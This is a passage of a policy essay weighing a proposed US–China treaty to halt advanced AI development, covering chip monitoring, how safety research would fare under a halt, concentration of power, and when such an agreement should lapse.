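Such an option can be valuable even if governments will probably never use it. Suppose there is a one in five chance that they will soon discover that the risk is 30% without an agreement and 10% with one. Signing would then reduce the risk by 20 percentage points, a net benefit to a state of 15 points after subtracting drawbacks equivalent to 5. If governments could not build the necessary inspections in time after the discovery, having them ready is worth one fifth of that benefit today, or 3 points.

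Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin now to locate AI chips, fund monitoring devices that are hard to tamper with, train inspectors, and set up hotlines between Washington and Beijing. They cite an estimate that secure monitoring built into chips would take two to five years to develop, but their draft treaty gives members only 120 days to declare their chip clusters and move them into monitored sites. If inspectors could not confirm what a chip was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. A treaty signed in an emergency would therefore interrupt more harmless uses of AI, and cost its members more, than one they had prepared for.

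Preparation can also encourage delay, because a government that believes it can stop at any time has less reason to slow down today. This would be risk compensation caused by an institution. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because nobody can tell in advance which model will be dangerous. Once such a model existed, inspectors would have to monitor how people used AI as well as how they trained it, which would be much more intrusive. Governments could partly address this by agreeing beforehand on warning signs, such as a model that can do most AI research without help, and on a requirement to meet within days if one appears, though they could still meet and do nothing.

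### Safety research under a halt

A halt is supposed to give alignment researchers time, but their work can also make AI more capable. If they discovered a method like training with human feedback during a halt, it could fall under the draft's ban on research that greatly increases capability. The method would also have to be on the approved list before anyone could use it in a monitored training run, unless officials granted an exception. Officials who applied these rules strictly could block the research that the halt was meant to allow, but leniency might let laboratories describe ordinary product development as safety work.

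Carlsmith would take more risk. He wants AI systems to do much of the alignment research because human researchers are few and slow, so an agreement would have to allow enough computing power and sufficiently capable models for this work. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems would be both capable enough to help and safe enough to trust. Governments could confine such work to secure sites and review the results before publication. That would slow the spread of dangerous methods, but it would also slow other safety researchers by making it harder to build on each other's work.

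### Who holds the power

Control over AI could itself become dangerous. Carlsmith is not very worried about national regulators, because an agency can approve a product without making it, as the American aviation regulator does with aircraft. No such neutral authority exists between countries, and governments might merge their work into one project that both builds the most powerful AI and decides whether it is safe. The last of Scher and colleagues' conditions for lifting the halt, a globally monitored project, could lead to such a merger. In their draft, only the Executive Council can adopt amendments, so the other members could only make recommendations to Washington and Beijing.

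Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because perhaps one to ten people would control an aligned superintelligence built by a private company. This is a fair reason to prefer their agreement to doing nothing, but it doesn't justify giving two governments all the votes. The AI Futures Project's plan to keep several companies in several countries at similar levels would spread power more widely, though inspectors would have more developers to watch. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring them to publish what they do, and adding sunset clauses, which end an arrangement on a set date unless its members renew it.

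### When a treaty should lapse

An agreement should end when its burdens outweigh its benefits. If a technical fix worked so well that the risk was 0.4% without an agreement and 0.2% with one, the agreement would add only 0.2 points for a state that puts the loss at 100 points. Even inspections with a burden of half a point would no longer be worthwhile. A state that put the loss at 1,000 points, because it also counted future generations, would gain 2 points from the agreement. It should keep the inspections, but not limits with a burden of 5 points.

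The hard part is estimating the risk without the agreement while the agreement is still in force. A decade without accidents might mean that the fix works, or that the limits do. Several kinds of evidence would help to tell these apart:

- Researchers predict how each new generation of models will behave before anyone trains it, and are right several times in a row.
- Experts from rival countries, with large rewards for success, fail to make the method break.
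- Developers keep using the method after governments stop requiring it for less dangerous systems.
- Separate evidence shows that misuse and seizures of power have become unlikely too.

Whether developers use the method voluntarily matters most for the treaty, because it distinguishes Fix A from Fix B. If developers abandon a method as soon as they are allowed to, governments have a reason to keep the requirement, however well the method works. If all the evidence is good, governments could relax the limits in stages, starting with the least dangerous systems, and keep inspectors in place until the end to catch mistakes. A staged approach can't remove all doubt about superintelligence, where a mistake might be impossible to reverse.

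An agreement might still outlast the danger that justified it, because a country that is behind may gain from keeping a halt in place. The draft has no end date, and either the United States or China could veto any relaxation. A state can withdraw with a year's notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters. This requirement discourages a race after withdrawal, but it also makes it hard for a state to leave when it is right that the treaty is no longer needed.

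A sunset clause has the opposite weakness. If each of the two governments would agree to a justified decision 70% of the time, independently of the other, both would agree 49% of the time. So about half the time, limits that should be lifted would stay in place without a sunset clause, and limits that should stay would expire with one. Which mistake is worse depends on the limit. Restrictions on ordinary research and smaller models could reasonably expire unless both governments renew them. Limits on superintelligence should stay until both agree to lift them, because lifting them too early could be fatal, while keeping them too long would mostly delay the benefits.
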